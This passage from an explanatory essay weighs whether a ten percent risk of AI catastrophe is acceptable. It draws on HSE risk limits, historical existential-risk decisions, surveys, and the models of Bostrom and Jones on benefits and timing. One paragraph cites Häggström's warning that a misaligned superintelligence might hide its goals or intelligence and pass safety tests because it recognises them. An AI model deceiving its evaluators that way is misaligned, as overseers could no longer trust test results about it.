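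p = 1 − 0.90^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105, or 1.05 percent a year

0.0105 ÷ 0.0001 ≈ 105

The risk is about a hundred times the British limit for the public. That multiple depends heavily on the time span and on whose estimate is used, as the same conversion shows for other figures, including two from the 2022 forecasting tournament.

| Estimate of extinction risk | Risk per year | Multiple of the British public limit |
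|---|---|---|
| 10% within 10 years | 1.05% | 105 |
| 10% within 100 years | 0.105% | 10.5 |
| 3% by 2100 (AI experts) | 0.039% | 3.9 |
| 0.38% by 2100 (superforecasters) | 0.005% | 0.5 |

Only the superforecasters' estimate is below the limit. It is still about fifty times the level that HSE calls broadly acceptable, so the agency's rules would permit the activity only if the companies had done everything reasonably practicable to make it safer. The weaker conclusion, that the risk warrants serious safeguards, therefore holds even if the superforecasters are right and the ten percent figure is far too high.

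The comparison has limits. HSE calls its figures guidelines and says that they "rarely bite," because most British industries do much better. Between 1994 and 1999, for example, the public's yearly risk of death from gas was about one in 1.5 million. HSE also notes that a person's background risk of death, averaged over a lifetime, is about one in a hundred a year. An extra annual risk of 1.05 percent would roughly double that. This is a large increase, though perhaps not an unimaginable one to someone who thought only of their own death. A limit on individual risk is also the same whether 8.2 billion people each run a separate one percent risk or share a one percent chance of all dying together.

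### Larger disasters must be rarer

Regulators assess the risk of disasters that kill many people at once by plotting an FN-curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least that many people. A limit on acceptable risk slopes downward on this graph, so accidents that would kill more people must be rarer.

HSE based its limit on industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to people living nearby, and after improvements ministers judged the risk just tolerable. From that case HSE derived a rule that an accident killing 50 people or more at a single major site is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds one in 5,000 a year. A simple way to extend the rule is to keep F × N constant, which treats one accident with a thousand deaths as equal to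 a thousand accidents with one death each:

F = (1/5,000) × (50/N) = 0.01/N

The limit would be one in 100,000 a year for 1,000 deaths and about one in 820 billion a year for 8.2 billion deaths. A yearly risk of 1.05 percent would be more than eight billion times the second limit.

That last figure is only an illustration. HSE warns that its rule applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid even for a burst dam, and the Canvey Island decision did not involve a risk to the human species. Regulators also disagree about much smaller disasters. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million a year, under British rules for transporting dangerous substances, to one in 100 billion, under Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels. These limits differ by a factor of 100,000,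 but a ten percent chance of extinction is far above both.

The US Bureau of Reclamation, which owns many large dams, sees a case for reducing the risk when a dam's chance of failure reaches about one in 10,000 a year. *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, an article in the marketing publication PPC Land, describes dam safety more loosely. It reports that American frameworks class a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" and calls this the threshold at which the law requires action. That chance is about 2.1 percent a year, some two hundred times the Bureau's threshold.

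### Two technologies that people feared might kill everyone

These limits all concern accidents that most of humanity would survive. Scientists have twice had to consider seriously what chance of destroying the world would be acceptably low.

In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb could become hot enough to ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, who directed the bomb project's Chicago laboratory, later described the decision to go ahead to the novelist Pearl Buck. In her 1959 account, he would have stopped the work if the chance of vaporizing the earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Ten percent is about 33,000 times Compton's reported limit, which he set during a war against an enemy he believed might build the bomb first.

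Compton's story may not be accurate. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, disputed it and maintained that the calculations had shown ignition to be impossible. A 1946 Los Alamos report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, supports Bethe's account. The report compares the energy that burning nitrogen would release with the energy it would lose as radiation and finds that the losses are greater, but it does not calculate a probability. Buck's article is therefore reasonable evidence of how small a risk Compton thought he could accept, but poor evidence that anyone compared the risk with his limit.

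The other case began in 1999, shortly before Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York opened a new particle collider. Some people feared its collisions could create a strangelet, a hypothetical kind of matter that might convert everything it touched into more of itself. Brookhaven asked four physicists to review the danger, and three others, Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, wrote a separate assessment. Both groups pointed out that cosmic rays have struck the Moon at comparable energies for billions of years without destroying it. Using this kind of evidence, Dar and his colleagues calculated that the chance of a catastrophe was below two in 100 million.

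Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, thought this bound was much less reassuring than it seemed. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2004), he multiplied the bound by the world's population, then about six billion, and got 120 expected deaths. The most cautious bound from the Brookhaven review allowed 60,000. No laboratory would run an experiment that it expected to kill 120 bystanders. Kent compared the bounds with existing policy on radiation hazards and concluded that a consistent limit would be about one in a quadrillion (10¹⁵) a year, even without counting the lives of future generations.

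Kent objected to calling a risk acceptable because the number looked small, without first asking how small it needed to be. He did not claim that the collider was dangerous. The Brookhaven physicists had theoretical reasons to rule out a catastrophe, and the bounds from cosmic rays only supplemented them. The collider started up in 2000. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, later did similar reviews of its Large Hadron Collider and concluded that it presented no danger.

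Physicists went ahead in both cases because they believed the catastrophe was impossible or very nearly so. None of them argued that a chance of one in ten, or even one in a thousand, was worth taking. These cases support the third premise better than airline safety does, because the possible loss was the same as in the argument about AI. But there are only two of them, and in both a few scientists and officials decided for everyone else.

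### Choosing a risk and having it imposed

Some people accept a ten percent or higher risk of death for themselves, so the claim that nobody does is literally false. About half of long-term smokers die because of their habit, and many know the danger. Astronauts accepted a smaller personal risk when they volunteered to fly on the space shuttle again after its first loss. NASA lost two of its 135 shuttle missions, or about 1.5 percent.

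The engineer Chauncey Starr made the distinction between chosen and imposed risks central to the study of risk in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). He estimated deaths per hour of exposure for activities that people choose, such as hunting and skiing, and for risks they can hardly avoid, such as those from electric power. He concluded that the public accepts about a thousand times more risk from the activities it chooses. Starr argued that people who choose an activity can weigh its risks and benefits for themselves and give it up if they don't like the result, while people who make decisions for others may not share the danger.

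Starr inferred what people find acceptable from the risks they live with, but people may put up with a risk because they don't know about it or can't stop it. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues therefore asked people directly in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), and found that they considered many existing risks too high. Starr's factor of a thousand is also uncertain, since HSE's limit for workers, who have at least some choice about their jobs, is only ten times its limit for the public. But Starr, Fischhoff and HSE all support a stricter standard for imposed risks.

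An airplane passenger can decline to board, but a person who refuses to use AI is still exposed to the risks that AI companies take. The airplane analogy therefore understates the case against accepting a ten percent chance of AI catastrophe. If people refuse a ten percent risk even when they are free to choose it, they have more reason to refuse one that others impose on them.

A government can sometimes accept a risk on behalf of its citizens. British ministers did this for Canvey Island after a debate in Parliament, although the people living beside the installations had not individually agreed. But a danger to the whole species affects people in every country, so no national parliament can accept it for everyone. Surveys come closest to showing whether the public accepts such a risk, but they usually cover only one country.

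Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, describes a survey of 933 Australians by his team at the University of Queensland. Ninety-four percent expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Half would not accept even a 1 percent risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Eighty percent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, and a majority would accept a 50-year delay.

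These answers support the premise more strongly than the airplane question does, because Noetel's team named a benefit and used risks well below ten percent. They also show the public is divided, since half of respondents did not reject a 1 percent risk on those terms. Respondents didn't have to give anything up, and someone who endorses a ten-year delay in a survey may feel differently if it meant losing a medicine or a job.

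Noetel estimates that AI is at least 4,000 times more dangerous than commercial flying, as if five Boeing Dreamliners crashed every day. Flying kills about 150 people a year, so his estimate implies about 600,000 deaths a year from AI. Since AI is not killing people at that rate, the figure makes sense only as an average over many possible futures, most of which have no catastrophe.

### What a limit for AI might look like

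Stuart Russell has compared AI development to nuclear power as well as to Russian roulette. In talks and interviews, he has pointed out that a company can't open a reactor until it has convinced the regulator, with a detailed analysis, that a meltdown is extremely unlikely. He argues that AI developers should have to meet a stricter limit, because extinction would be far worse than a meltdown. Yet the leaders of some AI companies speak openly of risks of ten percent or more. If the limit for extinction were one in 100 million a year, a ten percent risk over a decade would be about a million times the limit. Russell's comparison, like the op-ed's comparison with new medicines, places the burden of proof on the company.

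Koessler and colleagues, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, have worked out how such a limit could work in practice. They distinguish a risk threshold, which limits how likely a given harm may be, from a capability threshold, which sets what an AI system can do before its developer must add safeguards. AI companies had already begun to use capability thresholds. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to define the point at which severe risks would become intolerable, but they could define it by capabilities alone. Koessler and colleagues found no company with a clear limit on the likelihood and severity of the harm it would accept.

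One proposal is for a company or, preferably, a regulator to begin by choosing a risk threshold, such as a maximum increase in the probability of a deadly biological attack. Analysts then trace the steps by which an AI system could contribute to the attack and estimate how capable it would have to be to push the risk over the threshold. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company must add safeguards before it goes further. Setting the limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide that a risk is acceptable after it has spent money on the system.

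A company would still have a reason to produce a low estimate. As a partial remedy, Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about each step of an attack, so that none of them controls the final figure. They also warn that if regulators define the increase in risk as only what a company adds to the danger from its competitors, all the companies can behave recklessly while staying within their limits.

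They do not name an acceptable probability of extinction. They think estimates of AI risk are so unreliable that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them, and they recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds for now. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) says it is still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that most AI risk-management standards predate today's general-purpose systems and were meant for narrower ones. Uncertainty about the exact limit matters more to someone who believes the risk is one in 10,000 than it does to the moderate-probability argument, because ten percent is above any limit that a regulator has set for a far smaller disaster.

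### Does the comparison treat AI unfairly?

James Hammitt, a risk analyst at Harvard, suspects that people judge new dangers by a different standard. "We tolerate risks that we're used to but fear the new ones," he told Broad and Metz. He added that AI worries people greatly because they neither understand it nor feel in control of it. The British government responded to that kind of concern after four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993. It introduced licenses for companies that offer certain adventure activities, even though few people had died doing them before. HSE says it did so because society expects a very high standard of care from such companies.

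Hammitt's observation is a good reason to doubt people's first reaction to a small, unfamiliar risk. It is a weaker objection to the moderate-probability argument, because a ten percent chance of death would be extremely high even for a familiar technology. It may even mean that people worry too little about older dangers. Broad and Metz report that Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from a pandemic at one in 30 over a century, or about 0.034 percent a year, which is more than three times the British limit. Governments have not stopped everything that contributes to this risk. If Ord is right, societies tolerate a fairly high risk of existential catastrophe, though few people would say they agreed to it.

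A more difficult objection is that safety standards assume failure rates that someone can measure or calculate. Engineers can test a valve thousands of times and combine the results with records of earlier failures. Even then, the FAA says that a calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable, and it also requires engineering judgment. The ten percent for AI is a judgment with no such calculation behind it, so dividing it by the British limit gives a multiple that looks far more precise than it is. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more systematic way to assess AI risks, but acknowledges that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to assess those risks reliably.

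Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates dangers even when nobody can measure them. When ordinary methods fail, its staff construct credible scenarios, ranging from the most likely bad outcome to the worst possible one, and base the controls on those. If they suspect that a chemical causes cancer, for instance, they may assume that it does. HSE does not treat a lack of evidence of risk as evidence of safety, although it gives some weight to a thorough search that keeps finding nothing. It admits that relying on worst cases can overestimate risks, alarm the public and impose costs out of proportion to the benefits.

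In rare cases, HSE considers banning an activity because it can't find a control measure it is confident would work. One example is 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that readily turns from solid to vapor, which makes exposure very hard to control. Britain banned its manufacture and use in 1967. Hubinger says that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which is a similar lack of a reliable control whether the risk is ten percent or one percent. But the ban on 2-naphthylamine was easier to justify in one respect, because manufacturers could use other chemicals instead.

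## Do the benefits of AI change the answer?

Unlike 2-naphthylamine, superintelligence may have no substitute, and people would lose a great deal by giving it up if it could cure most diseases. The airplane question leaves out this loss because it doesn't mention what passengers would gain by flying.

Suppose instead that everyone at the gate has a fatal illness, and the only hospital that can treat it is at the destination. Many people would board a plane with a 10 percent chance of crashing, although they would want the mechanics to keep working on it for as long as they could wait for treatment. The argument's third premise, that nobody accepts such odds in comparable cases, therefore depends on how dangerous it is to refuse.

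Nick Bostrom, who spent much of his career warning about existential risk, thinks that people alive today are in much the same position as those patients. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks whether it would be wildly irresponsible to expose the whole species to a one-in-ten chance of annihilation, and answers that about 170,000 people already die every day from disease, aging and other causes. At that rate, ordinary deaths take about 13 years to reach 820 million, the expected toll of a ten percent risk of extinction. The comparison somewhat favors his side, because most people who die now are old, whereas extinction would also kill the young.

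### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

Bostrom rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and instead compares developing AI to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. Without the operation, the patient's risk of dying on any given day is small, but they can expect to live only a few more months. They might die during the operation, but if it succeeds, they would gain many years of better health. Whether to operate, and when, depends on how dangerous the surgery is, how fast the disease is progressing and whether a more skillful surgeon may soon be available.

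The surgery analogy allows for benefits, which the roulette comparison leaves out, but it has two faults. A surgeon can usually estimate the risk from records of earlier operations, but there are no such records for superintelligence because nobody has launched one. The patient will also die without the surgery, whereas humanity can survive without AI. Bostrom writes that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies," which is true of each person now alive but not of the species, because people have children.

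His first model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live without it. With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when:

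(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

The break-even risk, at which going ahead and holding back have equal expected value, is therefore about 97 percent. If medicine improved much less and people could expect only 60 years, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent. For a ten percent risk, the same equation gives the life expectancy, L, that a successful launch would have to achieve:

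0.90 × L = 40, so L ≈ 44.4 years

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| 40 years (no gain) | 0% |
| 44.4 years | 10% |
| 60 years | 33% |
| 80 years | 50% |
| 1,400 years | 97% |

On these terms, a gain of about four and a half years of life is enough to justify a ten percent risk, so the case doesn't depend on thousand-year lives. Bostrom also allows for improvements in the quality of life. If AI added no years but made each year about 11 percent better, a ten percent risk would again break even.

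Most people value a distant century of life less than the next few decades. Bostrom allows for this in later versions by discounting future years, for example by 3 percent a year. Applied to the simple choice between launching now and never launching, that discount lowers the break-even risk from 97 percent to about 44 percent. He also considers people who value each added year less than the one before. He notes that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. But his adjustment for this is fairly mild. Someone who followed it would still accept up to about a 40 percent chance of death to double their remaining life.

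The model is a much better objection to the stronger conclusion, which calls for a halt, than to the weaker one, which calls for safeguards. Greater promised benefits strengthen the case for safeguards, because people would lose more from a careless launch. If a successful launch gives everyone 1,400 years, lowering the risk from ten percent to nine adds 14 years to everyone's life expectancy, which is more than a third of the 40 years that people have left now.

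### How long to wait

A patient can sometimes postpone surgery until it is safer, and Bostrom's second model gives humanity the same option. Each year of delay allows safety research to reduce the risk, but some people die before the launch and miss the benefits. The best delay, t*, balances the two:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of launching today, and m₀ (1/40) and m₁ (1/1,400) are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. Safety work reduces the risk at rate r, which is −ln(1 − g) if the risk falls by a fraction g each year. When the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, people gain the most life expectancy from an immediate launch.

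In the model, 2.5 percent of people die during a year of waiting. If the launch carries a ten percent risk, a tenth of them would have died in it anyway, so the delay deprives slightly more than 2 percent of the population of their chance at a long life. Waiting is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by about a fifth in that year, from 10 percent to 8. Bostrom finds that very fast and very slow safety progress both favor a short wait, because fast progress soon makes AI safe enough to launch and slow progress reduces the risk too little to justify waiting longer.

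This result depends heavily on the death rate. Bostrom chose 2.5 percent a year so that people would have 40 years left on average, but real deaths are concentrated in old age, and most people now alive are not close to it. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.76 percent of the population a year. Over a delay of a few years, that is the more realistic cost. The same formula then gives much longer delays for a launch that would carry a ten percent risk today:

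| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay at 2.5% deaths a year | Best delay at 0.76% deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None |
| 10% | None | 4.7 years |
| 20% | 5 weeks | 5.4 years |
| 30% | 1.3 years | 4.7 years |
| 50% | 1.6 years | 3.4 years |
| 90% | 1.0 year | 1.5 years |

With the real death rate, a ten percent risk justifies waiting if safety improves by as little as about 6 percent a year. If it improves by 10 percent a year, the best choice is to wait nearly five years and launch at a risk of about 6 percent. So even people who care only about their own life expectancy have a reason to refuse a ten percent risk today if they expect steady progress on safety. But this reasoning supports a delay of only a few years, and someone who wanted to wait for the risk to fall below one in a thousand would need a different argument.

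Bostrom's more elaborate models also include a pause. He expects safety researchers to learn most once they have an AGI system, because they can test it directly and use it to help with the work. He assumes very rapid progress for the first weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a long slowdown. In many of his scenarios, the best policy is to develop AGI quickly and then wait months or a few years before deploying it, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He admits that an actual pause could go badly, for instance by moving development to less careful countries, and says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

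This plan assumes that a finished but undeployed system is reasonably safe to keep and that tests will show how dangerous it is. In Bostrom's model, a system with a ten percent risk fails a test only one time in ten, so the tests can identify a terrible system but usually can't distinguish a ten percent risk from a twenty percent one. Real tests could be even less informative. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence would probably understand its situation well enough to hide its goals or its intelligence. If so, a system might pass a test because it is safe or because it recognized the test.

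### Who counts, and who decides

Bostrom's calculations cover only people alive now, as he says in his subtitle and explains at the start. Philosophers call this a person-affecting view. On an impersonal view, the loss of all later generations also counts, and Bostrom leaves that analysis for future work. Häggström finds the choice hard to excuse because Bostrom's earlier papers helped found longtermism, the view that the long-run future deserves great moral weight. He suspects that the restriction works as a deniability clause, letting Bostrom disown any reckless recommendation by saying he was only working out what one view implies.

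In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom replied that he doesn't consider the person-affecting view correct as a complete theory. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible mixed view, and that studying the parts separately is useful. He also argued that voters and governments act more as if they care about existing citizens than as if they care equally about everyone who might ever live. This is a fair description of politics, but a person can give future generations less weight than the living and still care whether there are any.

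A short calculation shows how much weight they need. Let F be the number of years that later generations will live, divided by the number of people alive today. If the population stays the same size, F is roughly how long humanity lasts after the present generation. Suppose that extinction is the only thing that can take those years away and that a successful launch doesn't change them. If L is again life expectancy after a successful launch, a ten percent risk breaks even when:

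0.90 × (L + F) = 40 + F

If AI would extend life expectancy to 60 years, F is 140, so someone who counts all future years equally and expects humanity to last longer than about 140 years should refuse the gamble. If AI would extend life expectancy to 1,400 years, F is 12,200. A much smaller concern for the future also makes a difference. One reader of the paper asked what would happen if people were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. In Bostrom's timing model, using his death rate and a ten percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, such people could wait about six and a half years instead of launching at once. The risk would by then be about five percent.

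The calculation with F makes holding back look safer than it is, because other dangers could also end humanity. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the danger of launching superintelligence against those other dangers, which a well-designed superintelligence might remove. He was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also concludes that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even larger risks.

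A delay in building superintelligence has to reduce the risk from AI by much more to benefit people alive today than to improve humanity's chance of survival. Toby Ord's estimate of the existential risk from pandemics works out at about 0.034 percent a year. If that were the only other danger and superintelligence would remove it, a year's delay would improve humanity's chance of survival whenever it lowered the risk from AI by more than about 0.03 percentage points. In Bostrom's model, a year's delay has to lower the risk by about two points to benefit people alive today.

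Another objection is to how the go/no-go model counts deaths. Bostrom notes that p(doom) can stand for the fraction of the population that a launch is expected to kill. One reader therefore imagined a launch that is certain to kill 97 percent of people and lets the rest live 1,400 years, which the model values the same as a 97 percent chance that everyone dies. At ten percent, the equivalent is a launch that is certain to kill 820 million people so that the others can live a little longer. Most people would be appalled by that, but the original gamble is arguably worse because it might leave nobody to carry on.

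Bostrom answered that his model was meant to show when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He added that there may be moral reasons to treat a lottery of killings differently from allowing technology to progress, and that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. Both points help explain why the alternative deal horrifies people. In making them, he also concedes that a rise in average life expectancy doesn't settle whether a risk is acceptable, which is what critics wanted to show.

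The benefits might be unequal as well. Bostrom argues that old, sick and poor people should generally want superintelligence sooner. If it added 20 years to every life, a person with eight years left would gain from a launch with a risk of up to 71 percent, while a child with 70 years left would gain only if the risk were below 22 percent. Bostrom thinks that giving priority to the worst off would therefore favor an earlier launch. He rejects the opposite view, that people who reach about 70 have had a full life and gain little from more years. He thinks old age seems worth less mainly because of illness and loneliness, which AI might cure.

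His main calculations nevertheless assume that everyone gets the longer life. If only a fifth of the population did, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 312 years, which still gives a break-even risk of 87 percent. But for the other four-fifths, the break-even risk would be zero, because they would face the same chance of death without gaining any extra years. Some readers feared worse outcomes, such as a few powerful people using AI to keep everyone else in servitude. Bostrom's models treat death as the worst result, so they leave out futures that people would consider worse than death.

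Häggström thinks the people who bear the risk should decide whether to take it. He accepts that requiring the consent of every person on Earth would amount to a complete ban, which even he thinks may go too far, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree first. He complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent, even though the patient in Bostrom's own analogy decides whether to have the operation.

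Häggström also doubts that ordinary people share the values in the models. He expects that most people, if asked what risk of being killed in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would find the question absurd and wouldn't accept even 1 percent. The Australian survey by Noetel's team gives him some support. Half of the respondents refused even a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, although the 20 extra years of life they were offered would alone justify a 33 percent risk in Bostrom's simplest model. They may have been thinking of their grandchildren, or they may not have believed in the benefit. Bostrom warns that people's stated preferences can differ from their real interests, but a government that overruled people for that reason would need to be very sure it understood their interests better than they did.

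Finally, people might get some of the benefits without superintelligence. Several readers complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely medicine is to slow aging by other means. He does think that if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching AGI, since most of them would live to see it. He replied that progress in longevity medicine has been slow so far. Still, the gain from superintelligence is only what it would provide beyond what safer tools could provide in the same period. A ten percent risk is worth taking for four and a half extra years only if people couldn't get those years another way.

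### How much risk is wealth worth?

Longer lives account for most of Bostrom's result. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones also asks how much risk would be worth taking for faster economic growth. His paper, published in a journal in 2024, is unrelated to Harris and Raskin's talk of the same title.

In his simpler model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year, about five times the usual American rate, but each year of using it also brings a 1 percent chance of extinction. An imaginary planner decides when to stop. As people grow richer, they have more to lose, and the planner stops when:

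v = g/δ

Here g is the yearly growth that AI provides, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones estimates v from the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people or regulators will pay, per death avoided, to reduce small risks of death. In the United States this is around $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. The ratio g/δ is 10, so the planner should keep using AI until v rises from 6 to 10.

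How long that takes depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to people who are already well off. Economists describe this with the curvature of a utility function, which assigns a number to the well-being people get from their consumption, c. Jones first uses logarithmic utility, where each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If today's consumption is 1, then v = 6 + ln c, which reaches 10 when c is e⁴, or about 55. At 10 percent growth, this takes 40 years. The planner accepts the chance of extinction over that time, which is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three, in exchange for making people 55 times richer if humanity survives.

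Even with logarithmic utility, this result depends heavily on the assumed yearly risk. If that risk is 2 percent instead of 1 percent, g/δ is only 5, which is less than 6, so the planner never uses AI. Jones says that he made up both risks to illustrate the trade-off. One in three is therefore the best total risk under one set of assumptions, not a general limit.

Stronger diminishing returns change the answer as well. Jones measures their strength with a number called γ, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. When γ is 2, utility takes the form:

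u(c) = 7 − 1/c

At today's consumption this equals 6. Infinite wealth would raise it only to 7, a gain of one sixth, whereas death would reduce it to 0. With γ at 2 and a yearly risk of 1 percent, the planner stops after 4.5 years, when consumption is 57 percent higher and the total risk is about 4 percent. With γ at 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, at a total risk of about 2 percent.

Jones's second model fits the moderate-probability argument better, because the risk comes all at once when people adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. Counting mortality, the planner discounts the future by 2 percent a year. With γ at 2, the value of the future per person is:

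Without AI: 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 325

With AI: 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) ≈ 341.7

The break-even risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent. Even if AI made everyone infinitely rich on the first day, the value would rise only to 350 and the break-even risk to 7.1 percent, because people who would have grown fairly rich anyway gain little from getting there sooner. But if AI also halves mortality, from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, the planner discounts the future by only 1.5 percent a year, the value rises to about 458, and the break-even risk becomes 29 percent.

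| Strength of diminishing returns (γ) | Break-even risk for 10% growth | For infinite wealth | For 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Wealth alone doesn't justify a ten percent risk in the lower two rows. The first row uses logarithmic utility, which implies that the planner would accept any risk short of certain annihilation in return for infinite wealth. Jones finds this implication unappealing, which is a reason to prefer the lower two rows. Many economists also use values of γ above 1.

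Longer life has a much larger effect because, as Jones puts it, it is "in the same units" as the risk. A second house adds little for a person who already has plenty, but another year of life is still a full year. With γ at 2 and 10 percent growth, a ten percent risk breaks even if mortality falls from 1 percent a year to about 0.9 percent, which raises life expectancy in the model from 100 years to about 112. In both this economic model and Bostrom's medical one, the answer therefore depends mostly on whether AI would lengthen people's lives, and a fairly small improvement is enough.

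In Jones's model, concern for future generations can justify taking more risk, contrary to the usual assumption that it always favors caution. If AI only makes people richer, the highest risk a planner will accept falls toward zero as the planner discounts the future less. If AI also lowers mortality, that limit can rise above 90 percent, because all later generations would live longer too. In a simple example without discounting, doubling everyone's life expectancy would justify a 50 percent risk of extinction. The case for taking more risk holds only if the risky launch is the only way to get the longer lives. If a later, safer launch could give future generations the same lives, they would lose little from the wait.

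Jones says he isn't trying to settle whether to shut AI down. He leaves out the option of waiting for a safer system, and he studied spending on safety separately. He notes that his planner, like Bostrom's model, treats a ten percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of ten percent of the population. Many people feel that the chance of extinction is worse, and he acknowledges that their view could lead to lower limits.

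His results also imply that people will disagree about how much risk is acceptable even if they agree on the probability of disaster. A very poor person gains a great deal from higher consumption and might reasonably accept a danger that a rich person would refuse. Any single worldwide limit on risk would therefore override the preference of one of them.

### Aaronson's limit

Few people have publicly stated the largest risk they would accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson did so in *Should GPT exist?* in February 2023, while working on safety at OpenAI. He defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, such as what preceded the Big Bang. He confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02."

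Some readers took Aaronson's figure of 2 percent as his estimate of the danger. He corrected them in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* and then gave an estimate, which also happened to be about 2 percent. This was the probability that the race to build generative AI, which produces text and images, would play a central causal role in human extinction. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central role in saving humanity, and he favored continuing AI research "with extreme caution."

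Aaronson's limit is a personal confession, not the result of a model. It is notable mainly because he is enthusiastic about AI and opposed shutting it down, yet for its intellectual rewards he would accept only a fifth of the risk in the airplane question. If he came to believe the ten percent figure, those rewards would no longer justify the risk for him, and his case for going ahead would have to rely on AI's chance of saving lives or preventing other catastrophes.

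## Is this Pascal's wager in another form?

Supporters of the moderate-probability argument may have to say that even a 1 percent risk is too high. Some critics therefore suspect that no probability would ever be low enough when the possible loss is all of humanity, and that the argument repeats the bad reasoning of Pascal's wager.

### The wager and the mugging

The French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that people should believe in God even if they can't tell whether he exists. Believers gain eternal happiness if God exists, and if he doesn't, they lose only some time and a few pleasures. If p is the probability that God exists and c is the cost of belief, the expected value of believing is:

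p × ∞ − c = ∞

This holds for every p above zero, so the strength of the evidence for God doesn't matter. The best-known objection is that many religions promise an infinite reward, so the wager gives no reason to choose one over another. The blog essay *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* even describes a hypothetical God of Atheism, who hides from the world and punishes anyone who believes in him anyway.

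In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known people warning about superintelligence, showed that the problem doesn't require infinity. He imagined a stranger who threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people unless he is given five dollars. In this notation, 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with 7.6 trillion threes in it, and 3^^^^3 is far larger still.

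The story is almost certainly false, but multiplying a minuscule probability by such a number still gives an enormous expected loss. Yudkowsky worried about an AI system that made this calculation literally. Under a common formal rule, the longer a claim's shortest description is, the lower its probability. Since 3^^^^3 can be described in a few symbols, the number of victims can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. A person would laugh at the stranger, but a machine that followed the rule might pay. Yudkowsky said he had no satisfactory solution.

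Nick Bostrom turned the problem into a dialogue. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, has a mugger who forgot his gun ask Pascal for his wallet and promise to repay him many times over. Pascal at first has a sensible defense, which is that he finds larger promises harder to believe. The mugger then claims magic powers and asks how likely it is that he has them and would keep any promise, however generous. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). Only then does the mugger name the reward, which is 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra days of happy life:

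10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 expected days

Pascal hands over his wallet because the money in it is worth only one happy day to him. Philosophers use the term "Pascal's mugging" for any case like this, in which a tiny probability of an enormous outcome dominates an expected-value calculation and seems to demand absurd actions.

### The charge against AI risk

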